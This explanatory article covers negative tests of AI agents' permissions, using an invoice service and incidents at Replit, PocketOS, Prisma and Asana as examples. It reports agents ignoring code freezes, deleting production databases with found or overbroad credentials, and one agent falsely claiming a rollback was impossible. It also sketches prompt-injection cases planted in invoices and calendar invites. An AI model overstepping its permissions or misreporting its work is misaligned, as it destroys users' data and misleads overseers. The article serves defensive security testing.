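# Negative test cases for AI agent authorization

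## What a negative test of an agent's permissions is

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions in steps, using software tools such as a database, an email account or a payment service. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, or tool call. The program that runs the model passes this request to an outside system, which reads, writes, sends or runs something. Developers created 177,436 such tools between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, according to a count cited in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026). A growing share of those tools take actions rather than only look things up.

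A negative test checks that an agent cannot do something it should not be able to do. Most software tests are positive tests, in which the tester sends a valid request and checks for the right result. In a negative test, the tester sends a request that should fail, and the test passes only if the system refuses the request and the prohibited action has no effect. Negative tests are much older than AI agents, but they matter more for agents because an agent chooses its actions while it runs. Its developers therefore cannot list in advance every request it will send, though they can still list requests that must never succeed.

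### An agent with two customers

For example, a bookkeeping provider might run an accounts-payable agent, which handles the bills a company owes, for two customers, Firm A and Firm B. Suppliers email their invoices, and the agent reads each one, matches it to a purchase order and prepares a payment for an employee to approve. The provider keeps both firms' invoices in the same database. Each firm is a tenant, one of several customer organizations whose data the same service holds.

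When a clerk at Firm A tells the agent to check this week's invoices, the agent sends a tool call to the invoice service along with a credential, which is a token, key or proof that a caller presents to show who it is or what it may do. Every credential has a scope, the set of actions and resources it covers. Here the scope might be reading invoices and preparing payments, for Firm A only.

The invoice service then makes two checks. Authentication establishes who the caller is, and authorization decides whether that identity may perform a given action on a given resource at that moment. An agent with a genuine token passes authentication but may still have no right to read Firm B's invoices. Permission can also change over time, for example if the clerk left Firm A at noon.

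Authorization decisions follow from a policy, which may be a paragraph in a contract or a set of rules in code. They take effect at an enforcement point, the code that stands before a resource and lets a request through or refuses it. Many enforcement points deny by default, refusing every request that no rule expressly permits. If they allowed by default instead, and the provider added a tool for changing a supplier's bank details, every agent could use it until somebody wrote a rule against it. Surapani and colleagues describe how easily an agent that a company approved to read a calendar can later gain access to email, files or payments in this way, without anyone deploying new code.

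### Four parties to one request

Ordinary permission checks developed for situations in which the same person wants an action, chooses it and has their rights checked. For example, when a clerk logs in to a website and clicks on an invoice, the server checks whether the clerk may access it.

With an agent, the clerk asks for something, the model chooses the action, the program around the model holds the credential, and the invoice service receives the request. Surapani and colleagues point out that these can be four distinct parties, and that the service can often identify only the one that holds the credential. If the provider has given its program a single credential that covers both firms, which is the quickest way to get an agent working, a request for Firm B's invoice on behalf of Firm A's clerk looks exactly like a legitimate one.

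Computer scientists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its real authority on behalf of someone who has none. Surapani and colleagues trace a case very close to accounts payable. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, where one message contains an outsider's instruction to make a payment or forward data. The agent hands the job to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on that the user had allowed only reading. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Every identity check succeeded, even though nobody with the right to order the payment had ordered it.

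The conditions for this are common. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that draws on public comments, describes people who give their own passwords to agents, developers who give agents long-lived keys that work for anyone who holds them, and companies that never narrowed broad roles. These problems aren't new, but agents make them worse. An employee with too much access often never finds out, but an agent may well use the excess in its first week, because an agent with a broad goal may try several unexpected routes to it, including credentials that somebody left exposed.

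The check on an agent's permissions has to be in separate code that can stop the call. Surapani and colleagues accept that training and instructions such as "never access another customer's data" reduce how often a model proposes a forbidden action. But they argue that neither can serve as the enforcement point, because the model complies only with some probability, nobody can verify its behaviour against every hostile input, and it leaves no record of a policy decision.

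Where that code sits affects what it can decide. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the resource is hard to bypass but may have little information about the task. The review illustrates this with a calendar assistant whose user wants a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for salary information to be sent to an outside address. A check at the email service receives a valid token and an external recipient. Unless the call also includes information about its origin, the check must either block all external mail or let this message out. A check beside the model can block the proposed email, but it does nothing if a second agent calls the email tool directly. A tester therefore has to state which enforcement point a test exercises, because a pass at one point is no evidence about routes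 that avoid it.

### From an expectation to a test

A negative test has four parts: the starting state, the attempted request, what must not happen, and the evidence that it did not happen. A sentence like "the agent must respect customer boundaries," which might appear in a contract or design document, contains only the third part, and states it vaguely. To turn that sentence into a test for the accounts-payable agent, someone has to make at least five choices that it leaves open.

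A negative test first has to specify whose permissions it checks. "The agent" could mean the provider's program acting on its own account, a clerk at Firm A acting through that program, or one of the provider's administrators, who may have good reason to see both firms' records. For the administrator, opening Firm B's invoice is correct behaviour. This test checks the permissions of the clerk at Firm A, acting through the agent with a token that covers only Firm A.

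The tester also chooses an object, such as invoice B-2207, and confirms that it exists, because a request for a missing invoice fails regardless of permissions. One invoice may consist of several objects. If the scanned original is in a separate file store with its own enforcement point, it needs its own test, because a test of the database does not cover it.

Reading and listing also need separate treatment. A request to read B-2207 by its number should fail, but a request to list this week's invoices should succeed, because Firm A has a right to its own list. A tester who only looks for an error message will therefore get the list case wrong. The violation there would be a row from Firm B in the results, or a total that includes Firm B's invoices without showing them.

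The form the refusal should take is less obvious. A "Forbidden" reply confirms that invoice B-2207 exists, and if invoice numbers run in sequence, a caller who tries enough of them can work out how many invoices Firm B receives each month. "Not found" doesn't reveal whether the invoice exists, but it is also the reply to a mistyped number, which makes debugging and testing harder. Either reply is defensible, but the provider has to choose one, and the test then checks for it.

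Finally, the test should check the log. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording the task that led to the call, the chain of authority behind it, the inputs with sensitive fields removed, and the outcome and the rule that produced it. They also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The figure comes from an industry body and may not be representative, but it suggests many systems would refuse the request properly and still fail this part of the test.

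These choices give the following test for a single read. The right-hand column holds its positive control, a nearly identical permitted request that must succeed.

| Part | Negative test | Positive control |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Invoices A-1041 and B-2207 both exist and are unpaid. The clerk at Firm A has signed in, and the agent holds a current token for reading Firm A's invoices. | The same |
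| Attempted request | Read invoice B-2207 by its number | Read invoice A-1041 by its number |
| Required outcome | No field of B-2207 reaches the agent, and the reply does not reveal that B-2207 exists | The full invoice reaches the agent |
| Evidence | The reply is "not found". The log entry names the clerk, the agent, the invoice and the rule on tenants. A unique phrase planted in B-2207 appears nowhere in the reply or in the text the model has received. | The phrase planted in A-1041 appears in the reply, and the log shows a permitted read by the same clerk and agent |

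The tester should send this tool call directly to the invoice service, using the agent's own credential. Typing "show me Firm B's invoice" into the chat window also tests whether the model will attempt the call. If the model declines, no request reaches the enforcement point and the tenant rule is not tested.

A single test of this kind checks only one route to one record for one identity, and Firm B has thousands of records. But the provider, Firm A and Firm B can't disagree about whether the agent passed, whereas they could argue indefinitely about whether it was "respecting customer boundaries".

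### What counts as a pass

In testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a test passed. The oracle for a negative test could be the decision the system returned, the reason it gave for that decision, or the state of the resource afterwards.

The decision is the easiest result to check, but it is the weakest evidence that the rule works. Suppose the agent, working for Firm A's clerk, submits a payment against Firm B's invoice, and the payment service returns "denied". The rule on tenants may have blocked the payment. But the token may have expired, the tester may have mistyped the invoice number, or the payment service may have been down and some layer in front of it turned the failure into a refusal. In any of those three cases, the test would pass even if the rule on tenants didn't exist. This is a vacuous pass, meaning that the test passes for a reason unrelated to the rule it is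 meant to check. Researchers who use models to write access policies now measure how often this happens.

A message in the chat window is even weaker evidence that access was denied, because the model can write "I don't have access to that invoice" after the tool has already returned the invoice.

Checking the reason for a refusal rules out some of these errors. If the log shows that the tenant rule blocked the request, an expired token was not the cause. In a system that denies by default, the reason also distinguishes a request that a rule blocked from one that no rule allowed. In the second case, a broader permission added later, such as "accounts-payable agents may read invoices", could open Firm B's records without anyone changing a tenant rule. However, the reason comes from the same code that the tester is examining, and it can be correct even when the refused action still happens.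 For example, a payment service might queue a payment before comparing the tenants, correctly report a mismatch, and leave the payment in the queue, where a background job pays the supplier overnight.

The tester therefore also checks the system's state after the attempt, including the ledger, the payment queue and the outgoing messages, once the background jobs have finished. A read leaves the database the same whether or not the data got out, so for reads the tester checks the body of the reply, the text that entered the model's context and any temporary copy. An unchanged ledger doesn't by itself prove that the system denied the request, since a request that never arrived also leaves it unchanged. A good test uses all three oracles because each one misses failures that another catches.

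The three together still leave some doubt, and the positive control removes much of it. Surapani and colleagues argue that a mechanism that denies everything scores perfectly on a benchmark's measures of attack success but makes the agent useless. They note that studies almost always leave out how often a system refuses legitimate requests. Likewise, if the service refuses invoice A-1041 as well as B-2207, its refusal of B-2207 is no evidence that it distinguishes between the two firms.

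The control must differ from the negative test in one respect only. If the tester reads A-1041 with a fresher token or through another tool, the token or the tool may explain why that request succeeds and the forbidden one fails. A second control, in which a clerk at Firm B reads B-2207, keeps the invoice and changes the caller. Unlike the first control, it would expose a wrong invoice number in the negative test. If both controls succeed, neither the caller nor the invoice alone can explain the refusal, which leaves the combination of the two that the rule is meant to block. The controls should run right before and after the forbidden request, because a token that was valid for the first call may have expired by the third.

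### Where things stood in late 2026

There was plenty of demand for guidance. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper for a planned project on agents inside enterprises. It consists mostly of questions, such as how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action or act on behalf of a person, and how its logs can resist tampering. The paper excludes external agents from untrusted sources and contains no test cases. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session that NIST scheduled for November.

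NIST followed the paper in October with ten principles, published by Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, and co-authors. One of them bears directly on negative tests. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes it, a system should keep what an agent is permitted to do separate from what the agent decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet every principle. The project is to end in a practice guide with worked implementations from NIST's laboratories, but in mid-November the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as soliciting comments. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that federal agencies have used for AI since an executive order in September.)

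In a September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues found that existing benchmarks measure whether agents complete their tasks and resist prompt injection, which is text planted in a document or message to redirect the model. They called evaluations specific to authorization "underdeveloped" and proposed a suite of workflows in which every tool call is labeled with the correct decision and, if the call is forbidden, the requirement it would violate. Each workflow would also have harder adversarial variants that test the same requirement. The main result would be a curve plotting security against usefulness, so that a system could not score well by refusing everything.

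The review outlines five such workflows. In one, an agent at Company A asks an agent at Company B to verify an invoice, and the second agent queries Company B's own database. That query is legitimate as long as Company A can use the log to trace it back to one of its own people. In the adversarial variant, Company B's agent tries to use the token it received for this job to open Company A's internal records. Another workflow includes its own positive control, because an agent that writes a report must be able to save it in the assigned folder and must fail to write anywhere else.

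These are designs, and the review reports no system's score on them. Some of the labels need more work before anyone could run the suite. In the workflow on withdrawn access, a user allows an agent to query a database for an hour but withdraws access after 45 minutes. Queries before that point must succeed, and a query at minute 50 must fail even if the agent has kept a copy of its credential. For a query already running when the user withdraws access, the review requires only that the system "handle the case". It does not specify whether the query should finish, stop halfway or return nothing, so a tester cannot mark any of those outcomes as a pass until somebody decides which is correct.

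## The Replit database deletion and the test of a live boundary

Even when everyone agrees on the correct outcome, some part of the system has to enforce it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but the agent then deleted the app's production database, which held its live data.

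### The instruction and the access

Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SaaStr's own account adds that Lemkin had given eleven warnings in capital letters, but that detail is less certain than the rest. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings follows a complaint that the agent had made up a database of 4,000 fictional people, so the warnings may have concerned fake data. Either way, the agent had clear instructions to leave production alone.

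Nothing in the database enforced those instructions. According to SaaStr, the app kept development and live data in one database, which Lemkin hadn't realized, and the agent could write to it during ordinary work. When some queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands. It later wrote that it had panicked, but testers shouldn't treat that as a record of the cause, because a model's explanation of its own behaviour is also generated text. The agent's access to live data is well established. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which he called unacceptable.

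So the freeze existed only as text that the model read. The database received a valid command from an identity authorized to run it, and no rule enforced the freeze. A twelfth warning might have made a deletion less likely, but the database would still have accepted the command. Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on July 20, and The Register reported that the agent broke it within seconds.

The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and it worked, though Fortune describes the recovery as manual. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide had already said that a rollback reverses database changes. A tester who relied on the agent's report would have wrongly recorded a permanent loss.

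Masad soon announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze, and that seems right, since the user can leave it at any time. Separating the databases matters much more. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read production data only through a read-only copy.

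The agent can still affect production in one way. If it removes a column in development, that change reaches production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could lose data, lets the user try the app on a migrated copy, and waits for approval. The user now makes the decision, but can still lose data through carelessness. For instance, if the user renames a column but doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the column's data.

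### Similar deletions in 2026

The same thing happened the following April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential problem. It found another token and used it to delete the company's production database in about nine seconds. Good Morning America reported 30 hours of disruption.

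PocketOS had intended that token for a limited function, according to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, but it covered everything in the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that a narrower kind of token existed, but Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used Railway's programming interface (API), which deleted at once. In a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had explained this difference to another customer who lost a storage volume on April 13, twelve days before the founder of PocketOS posted about the deletion.

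Abdelwahab writes that Railway recovered all the data, and PocketOS's founder agreed that it was back. The deletion had spread to the backups and made them look unavailable, according to Abdelwahab. Early coverage was too pessimistic about the backups. Techzine reported that the deletion had removed them and that the latest restore point was months old.

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal project. The agent was using Prisma, a migration tool that changes a database's structure by running scripts. It ran a command that compares two database structures, and entered the live database's address in the setting for the "shadow database," a scratch copy used to work out the comparison. According to Prisma, the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. The command deleted all 22 tables. Antipov (2026), in *«База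 данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that the developer could restore most of the content from backups and other sources.

Prisma already had a safety checkpoint for AI agents, and eleven days before this incident it had extended the checkpoint to another command that can cause data loss (Prisma, 2026). But the agent erased the database with a command that sounds read-only, and the checkpoint covers only the commands on its list. The database would have been safe if the agent's credential had not allowed it to drop tables. Prisma has since gone further, and Prisma 8 has neither a reset command nor a shadow database.

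### The freeze as a set of tests

Suppose the provider of the accounts-payable service also uses a coding agent to maintain it. Firm A's accountants are closing the quarter, so the provider freezes the production database from Friday evening to Monday morning.

"Freeze" needs a definition before anyone can test it. Suppliers will keep sending invoices over the weekend, so the provider has to decide whether the service may record them. In this example, new invoices wait in a queue, everyone can still read production data, and only an on-call administrator can change the data or its structure. These rules give at least three tests.

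| Forbidden request during the freeze | Evidence that it had no effect | Positive control |
|---|---|---|
| Change the due date of test invoice A-9001, using the coding agent's own credential | The refusal comes from the database, and the invoice and its change history are the same as before | The same request succeeds once the freeze ends |
| Use the migration tool to drop an empty column that the tester added | The database refuses the command, and the table's structure is the same as before | The same migration succeeds once the freeze ends |
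| Delete a backup that the tester made for this purpose | The backup store refuses, still lists the backup, and can restore it | A backup administrator can delete the same backup |

The first two controls repeat the forbidden request after the freeze ends, so that only the freeze differs. The agent must never delete a backup, even when no freeze is in effect, so the control for backup deletion changes the identity instead.

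The migration tool needs its own test because it often connects with its own credential, which usually has more rights than the agent's. If the provider removes the agent's write access but not its ability to start the tool, the agent can still change production.

The tester should also try to lift the freeze with the agent's credential. PostgreSQL, the database software that Replit uses, has a setting that makes transactions read-only by default, but any session can switch it off for itself. With that setting on, a plain request to change the due date would fail and the test would pass, but an agent that read the error message and switched the setting off would be able to change the date. Removing the write permission from the agent's database account prevents this.

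### Auditing what a running agent can destroy

Tests like these cover only the actions somebody thought of. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) proposes a boundary audit that starts from the access a deployed agent actually has. The auditor picks one running agent and lists every destructive action it could take without a new human decision. For each action, the auditor records which identity would perform it, which resources it could affect, and what observation shows whether the system permits it.

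The list has to include indirect routes. An agent that can't delete a backup directly might still be able to take on an administrator's role, read a stored administrator token, change an access policy, or ask a helper service to delete it. The agent at PocketOS used a token it found on the user's machine, which a list of the agent's official tools wouldn't have included.

The next part of the audit covers recovery. If any identity within the agent's reach can delete both the live data and its backups, or shorten the backup retention period, Jarmak advises fixing that before changing prompts or filters. The agent can still read the time of the last backup and the result of the last restore test.

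Jarmak illustrates the danger with a practitioner's account of the Railway deletion and describes the backups as unrecoverable, but Railway recovered the data. The example still shows the danger, because one call with one token affected both the database and its backups.

Finally, the auditor takes one identity that normally has write access, makes it read-only, and adds a way to get temporary permission for one operation. In the accounts-payable service, that operation might be deleting a duplicate invoice, A-1058.

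| Identity | Request | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, read-only | Remove A-1058 | The database refuses |
| Escalated, for this operation only | Remove A-1058 | The invoice is gone |
| Escalated, for this operation only | Remove A-1059, drop the invoice table, or shorten backup retention | The database or backup store refuses each request |

The configuration passes only if every result is right. If the ordinary identity can remove the invoice, it isn't read-only, despite its label. If the escalated identity can't remove it, engineers will probably give the agent a broader credential to get the work done. If the escalated identity can also drop the table, approving the removal of one duplicate lets the agent delete every invoice. The tester should send the requests that ought to be refused while the temporary permission is still valid, because once it expires they would be refused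 even if the permission had been too broad.

For platforms that don't offer permissions this fine-grained, Jarmak suggests putting a small service in front of the platform that accepts only specific operations, such as "remove this duplicate," and doesn't expose the powerful credential. Otherwise a person has to approve each destructive request, and reviewers who see many nearly identical requests start approving them by reflex.

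Read-only access also does nothing to stop a leak. An agent that can read every supplier's bank details can still pass them on.

Jarmak acknowledges that the evidence is thin. It consists mostly of incident reports and accounts from single organizations, and no controlled study shows how many incidents these practices prevent. The case for the audit is that a tester can find out whether a given credential can delete a given backup. An agent's record of completing tasks is a poor substitute for that test. In a benchmark Jarmak cites, which planted risks in its tasks, 66% of 6,560 runs both completed the task and triggered a predefined signal of unsafe behaviour.

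### Testing deletion safely

A negative test of deletion is dangerous because if the test fails, the data has been deleted. Lemkin eventually concluded that there was no guarantee that Replit could run even a unit test, a small check of one piece of code, without deleting a database.

Testers usually use a disposable copy, where a wrongly permitted deletion does no harm. But a copy may not have the same permissions as the original. When a Replit user publishes an app, Replit applies changes to tables and columns from the development database to the production database, but it doesn't carry over grants, the database's record of who may do what. A deletion blocked in development might therefore succeed in production.

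A copy may also still be connected to the original. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told a Claude Code agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. The test copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to live folders. When the agent cleared the copy, it followed those pointers and deleted 48,218 live files. The agent was apparently trying to follow the developer's sensible instruction, but its account could still delete the originals. Before a destructive test, the tester should look for such links and give the test a credential that production would reject.

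Testers can use marked records to run a test in production itself. The tester creates an invoice from a fictional supplier for a trivial amount, keeps it out of real payment runs, and tries to delete it with the agent's credential. If the deletion succeeds, the provider has found the hole without losing anything of value. Marked records don't work for commands that affect a whole table or storage volume, so the tester needs a spare table or volume for those. The tester also has to confirm that the same rules apply to the spare, because administrators often grant permissions table by table.

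A dry run, in which a tool reports what it would do without doing it, is good for finding out how many records a command would affect. It is weaker evidence about permissions, because it may not trigger the database's permission checks. It also depends on how the tool defines a harmless operation, and the command that emptied the developer's 22 tables was a planning command.

In PostgreSQL, the tester can do better by opening a transaction, sending the deletion, and then rolling the transaction back. The database makes a real permission check, and if it wrongly allows the deletion, the rollback restores the data. But the open transaction can lock a table and hold up real users, and a rollback can't recall an email or payment that another system has already sent. It also wouldn't undo a migration tool's changes, because the tool commits them over its own connection.

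### Keeping the test after the incident

A regression test checks that an old fault has not come back. An incident is a good source of regression tests because it gives the tester a request that is known to have worked once.

The tester first saves the request, the credential's scope, and the configuration at the time. The conversation before the request is less useful, because a model given Lemkin's nine days of messages again might well not delete anything. As with invoice B-2207, the tester sends the request directly.

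The tester first runs the test against a copy of the system with the old configuration, where the deletion should succeed and the test should therefore fail. If the test passes there, it would have missed the original incident. Once the test has failed on the copy, the tester runs it against the repaired system, along with a positive control.

The test should also cover more than the exact command from the July 2026 incident, because a test that blocks only that command would miss the next tool with a similar setting. It should check the general rule that no credential available to an agent in development can change production, with the original command as one example.

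The test's requirements should depend on the repair. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) changed its API so that customers can undo the deletion of a volume for 48 hours. A token for the whole account can still delete a production volume, so a test that requires a refusal would fail on the repaired system, while a test that deletes a spare volume and restores it the next day would pass. PocketOS would want both tests, with a token limited to staging for the refusal test, because a deleted volume can be restored only if somebody notices within 48 hours.

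An agent's false reports can also become regression tests. Jarmak recommends comparing one of the agent's recent claims of finished work with the actual state of the system and keeping any mismatch as a test case. The Replit agent's claim that a rollback was impossible would make a good test case.

The provider should then rerun the suite whenever a change could affect an authorization decision. A new tool adds requests nobody has tested, and a new credential may have a wider scope than the one it replaces. An edited policy can open one resource while closing another. A new route, such as a second server that connects to the same database, may have no check at all. Jarmak's triggers are changes to roles, scopes, tool endpoints and the services that can act on an agent's behalf.

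When the model changes, tests that send requests straight to the database should give the same results, because they don't involve the model. If a result differs, something else has also changed. But a new model may try things that the old one never did, so the provider should also run the agent on realistic tasks in an isolated copy, record what it attempts, and write a direct test for any forbidden request that isn't yet in the suite.

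Suppliers can also make changes without any action by the provider. Replit, for example, is moving customers' development databases to new infrastructure. The move runs automatically when a user opens the app, and it saves the old connection details among the app's secrets. This creates a new route and leaves behind an old credential, but it doesn't change the customer's own code, so it wouldn't trigger a rerun of the tests. The provider therefore also needs to run the suite on a schedule, perhaps every night.

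## The Asana data exposure and tests of access across tenants

People soon noticed the deletions at Replit and PocketOS because data was missing. A leak between customers can go unnoticed for much longer because reading a record doesn't change it. On May 1, 2025, the project management software company Asana launched an MCP server, which lets AI tools read and change a customer's tasks and projects. On June 4, after the server had been running for 34 days, Asana found a bug that could have shown one organization's data to users in another.

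The security company UpGuard (2025) quotes the notice Asana sent to customers on June 16. Asana wrote that the bug could have exposed their information to "other Asana MCP users", that nobody had hacked its systems, and that it had taken the server down as soon as it discovered the problem. According to IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), Asana described the outage on its public status page as maintenance from June 5 and didn't mention a bug there until June 16. The server came back on June 17, and customers had to reconnect to it by hand.

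Asana said roughly 1,000 customers were affected, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. UpGuard writes that Asana notified every customer with a user who had used the server, so the figure probably counts the customers at risk, not those whose data somebody else read. Jessica Lyons, writing in The Register, found no indication that any user had seen another organization's information. This is weak reassurance because Asana relied partly on the recipients to recognize a leak, asking customers to review what they had read through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

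Asana disclosed very little about the cause. Lyons noted that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error and that a spokesperson promised a fuller report. In a 2025 filing to investors, Asana blamed a "flaw in the implementation" of its MCP feature, and it repeated the sentence in its filing for the quarter that ended in July 2026. The training organization SANS (2025) published comments from two of its editors, who attributed the exposure to a logic flaw and to incomplete enforcement of access controls. Asana's statements don't confirm either of these outside interpretations.

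Asana's *MCP Server* notice warned that the server was an experimental beta, but it gave access to real data. UpGuard believes the bug was in the first release. If so, only a test before launch could have prevented the exposure.

A regression test for the exposure starts from a request known to have caused it, and Asana hasn't published such a request. Other companies can still test whether one customer's data can reach another, but they have to try every route the data could take.

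### Permission for a single record

Object-level authorization determines whether a caller may perform an action on a particular record. The agent's token and its permission to use the invoice-reading tool are valid whether it requests invoice A-1041 or B-2207, so checking them doesn't establish whether Firm A's clerk may read that invoice. The service must also compare the invoice's owner with the firm in the token. Palo Alto Networks traces the flaw to code that checks whether a caller may use a function but never checks the object.

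The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranks this flaw first among the risks to programming interfaces. Its entry, translated into Japanese as *API1:2023 オブジェクトレベル認可の不備 (Broken Object Level Authorization)*, explains that the flaw is so common because servers usually don't fully track what a client is doing and rely on identifiers the client sends to decide which object to open.

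A correct invoice service looks up invoice B-2207 by both its number and its owner, which must be the firm in the caller's token. Developers can easily leave out the owner and look up the invoice by number alone, because ordinary tests, in which clerks open their own invoices, give the same result either way.

*API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* describes an attacker who changes "shop1" to "shop2" in a web address and receives the other shop's financial information. An agent could make the same kind of change without an attacker. Suppose a supplier bills both firms and quotes Firm B's invoice number in an email to Firm A, and Firm A's agent looks it up. If the tool also has a field for the firm's name, the model fills that in too, so the service has to take the firm from the token and reject any request that names a different one.

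Long random identifiers make guessing harder, but they don't solve this, because an agent can find an identifier in an email, a link or a log.

OWASP calls for an object-level check at every endpoint (an address where a service accepts requests) that receives an object's identifier and acts on that object. A request with two identifiers needs two checks. When the agent matches an invoice to a purchase order, the service might confirm that the invoice belongs to Firm A but open the purchase order without checking who owns it. The tester therefore sends Firm A's invoice with Firm B's purchase order, then Firm B's invoice with Firm A's purchase order.

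### Marked records in both firms

The tester works in a copy of the service that holds only invented data for both firms, and creates a clerk account at each firm with identical rights. AppSec Labs' *Authorization testing* asks clients for at least two accounts at the same privilege level in different tenants. OWASP's testing guide, which Y-Security's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema* (2026) reproduces, distinguishes horizontal access to the resources of someone of equal rank from vertical access to those of someone more senior. If Firm A's clerk tried to open a record reserved for Firm B's administrators, the service might refuse because of the clerk's rank, and the tester would not learn whether it enforces the boundary between the firms.

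Next, the tester gives Firm A three invoices and Firm B five. The correct total for Firm A's clerk is three. A total of five means the service counted only Firm B's invoices, and eight means it counted both firms' invoices.

One invoice in each firm carries markers. Invoice A-1041 comes from an invented supplier, Orlebar Freight, and B-2207 comes from Quillmoor Freight. Both names contain "Freight", so the tester can run one search for that word that should find the first invoice and miss the second. Each invoice also has an unusual amount, such as 4,718.03 for B-2207, because a number often stays the same when a model rewords the text around it. The scan, the comments and the description each contain a different code, so the tester can trace a leak to the component it came from.

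The tester must keep these markers out of the forbidden requests. If Firm A's clerk searches for "Quillmoor" and the service replies "no results for Quillmoor", an automatic check for the marker will report a leak that didn't happen.

Finally, the tester signs in as Firm B's clerk and finds B-2207 by every route in the table below. A search index can take a while to add a new record, and until it does, Firm A's search would miss B-2207 even if the service had no tenant rule.

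| Route | Attempt by Firm A's clerk | What counts as a leak | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct lookup | Read B-2207 by its number | Any field of B-2207, or a reply different from the one for an unused number | Firm B's clerk reads B-2207 |
| Search | Search for "freight" | Quillmoor in the results or suggestions, or a count above one | The same search finds Orlebar |
| List | List all invoices | A row from Firm B, or a total other than three | The list has all three of Firm A's invoices |
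| Export | Export all invoices, then try the download link for Firm B's export | A Firm B marker anywhere in the file, including hidden columns, or any part of Firm B's file | Firm A's file contains Orlebar, and Firm B's link works for Firm B's clerk |
| Attachment | Open the scan of B-2207 | Any part of the scan, its preview or the text extracted from it | The clerk opens the scan of A-1041 |
| Cached answer | Ask for the largest unpaid invoice just after Firm B's clerk asked the same thing | 4,718.03 or any other Firm B marker | Firm B's clerk asks again, and the log shows that the service reused its answer |
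| Stored memory | Ask the memory tool for saved payment instructions | A note that Firm B's clerk saved | Firm B's clerk retrieves the note in a new session |
| Background job | Request an email alert for when B-2207 is paid, then have Firm B pay it | An alert in Firm A's outgoing mail | The same steps with A-1041 produce an alert |

A cache keeps earlier results so that the service doesn't have to work them out again. If it stores each answer under the wording of the question alone, Firm A's clerk gets Firm B's answer when Firm B has already asked the same question, and the tenant check in the invoice service never runs. Because the order of the requests matters, the tester repeats the test with Firm A's clerk asking first. The control has to show that the service reused an answer, because the test would also pass if the service worked out every answer afresh.

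To test stored memory, the tester reads what the tool returned to the model. If the tool returned Firm B's payment instructions, they're in the model's context and may affect what it does next, even if the model leaves them out of its reply.

A background job often runs under its own credential, hours after the clerk has signed out, and that credential may cover both firms. The service might respond to the request for an alert on B-2207 with only "saved", then leak the payment date by email a week later. So the tester has to make the payment, wait for the job to finish, and check the outgoing mail.

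### Leaks that don't return the record

Some of these failures are easy to miss because no invoice from Firm B appears. Suppose the service picks the ten newest invoices from both firms and then removes Firm B's before replying. The clerk sees only four rows and a link to the next page. The six missing rows reveal roughly how busy Firm B has been. To catch this, the tester gives each firm enough invoices to fill several pages and checks that every page except the last is full.

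Error messages can leak titles. The reply "You do not have access to Quillmoor Freight, disputed invoice" correctly refuses the request but discloses the supplier and the dispute. Firm A could also learn which invoice numbers Firm B uses by creating invoices. If the service rejects B-2207 as "already in use", Firm A learns that another customer has an invoice with that number. Each firm should be able to use any number that it hasn't already used itself.

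The best check for direct lookups is to request B-2207 and then an invoice number that no firm has used, and compare the status codes, wording and response times of the two replies. A consistent difference lets a caller find out which invoices exist.

Marked records can also help after launch. The provider could keep two fictional customers in production and scan replies to real customers for the fictional customers' markers. This would detect a leak only if it included a fictional customer's data, but it wouldn't depend on a real customer noticing an unfamiliar supplier and reporting it.

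### How many tests to run

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends recording permissions in a matrix of features and roles, with data as an optional third dimension, and generating tests from it at every release. Its reasoning is that most authorization problems arise when developers add or change a feature without working out how it affects permissions.

The third dimension is essential for tests across tenants. OWASP's sample code calls four services as three kinds of user and compares the response codes with the expected ones. But it requests message number 1 for every user and doesn't check the content of the reply. It would detect that an ordinary user can delete messages, but not that one can read another user's messages.

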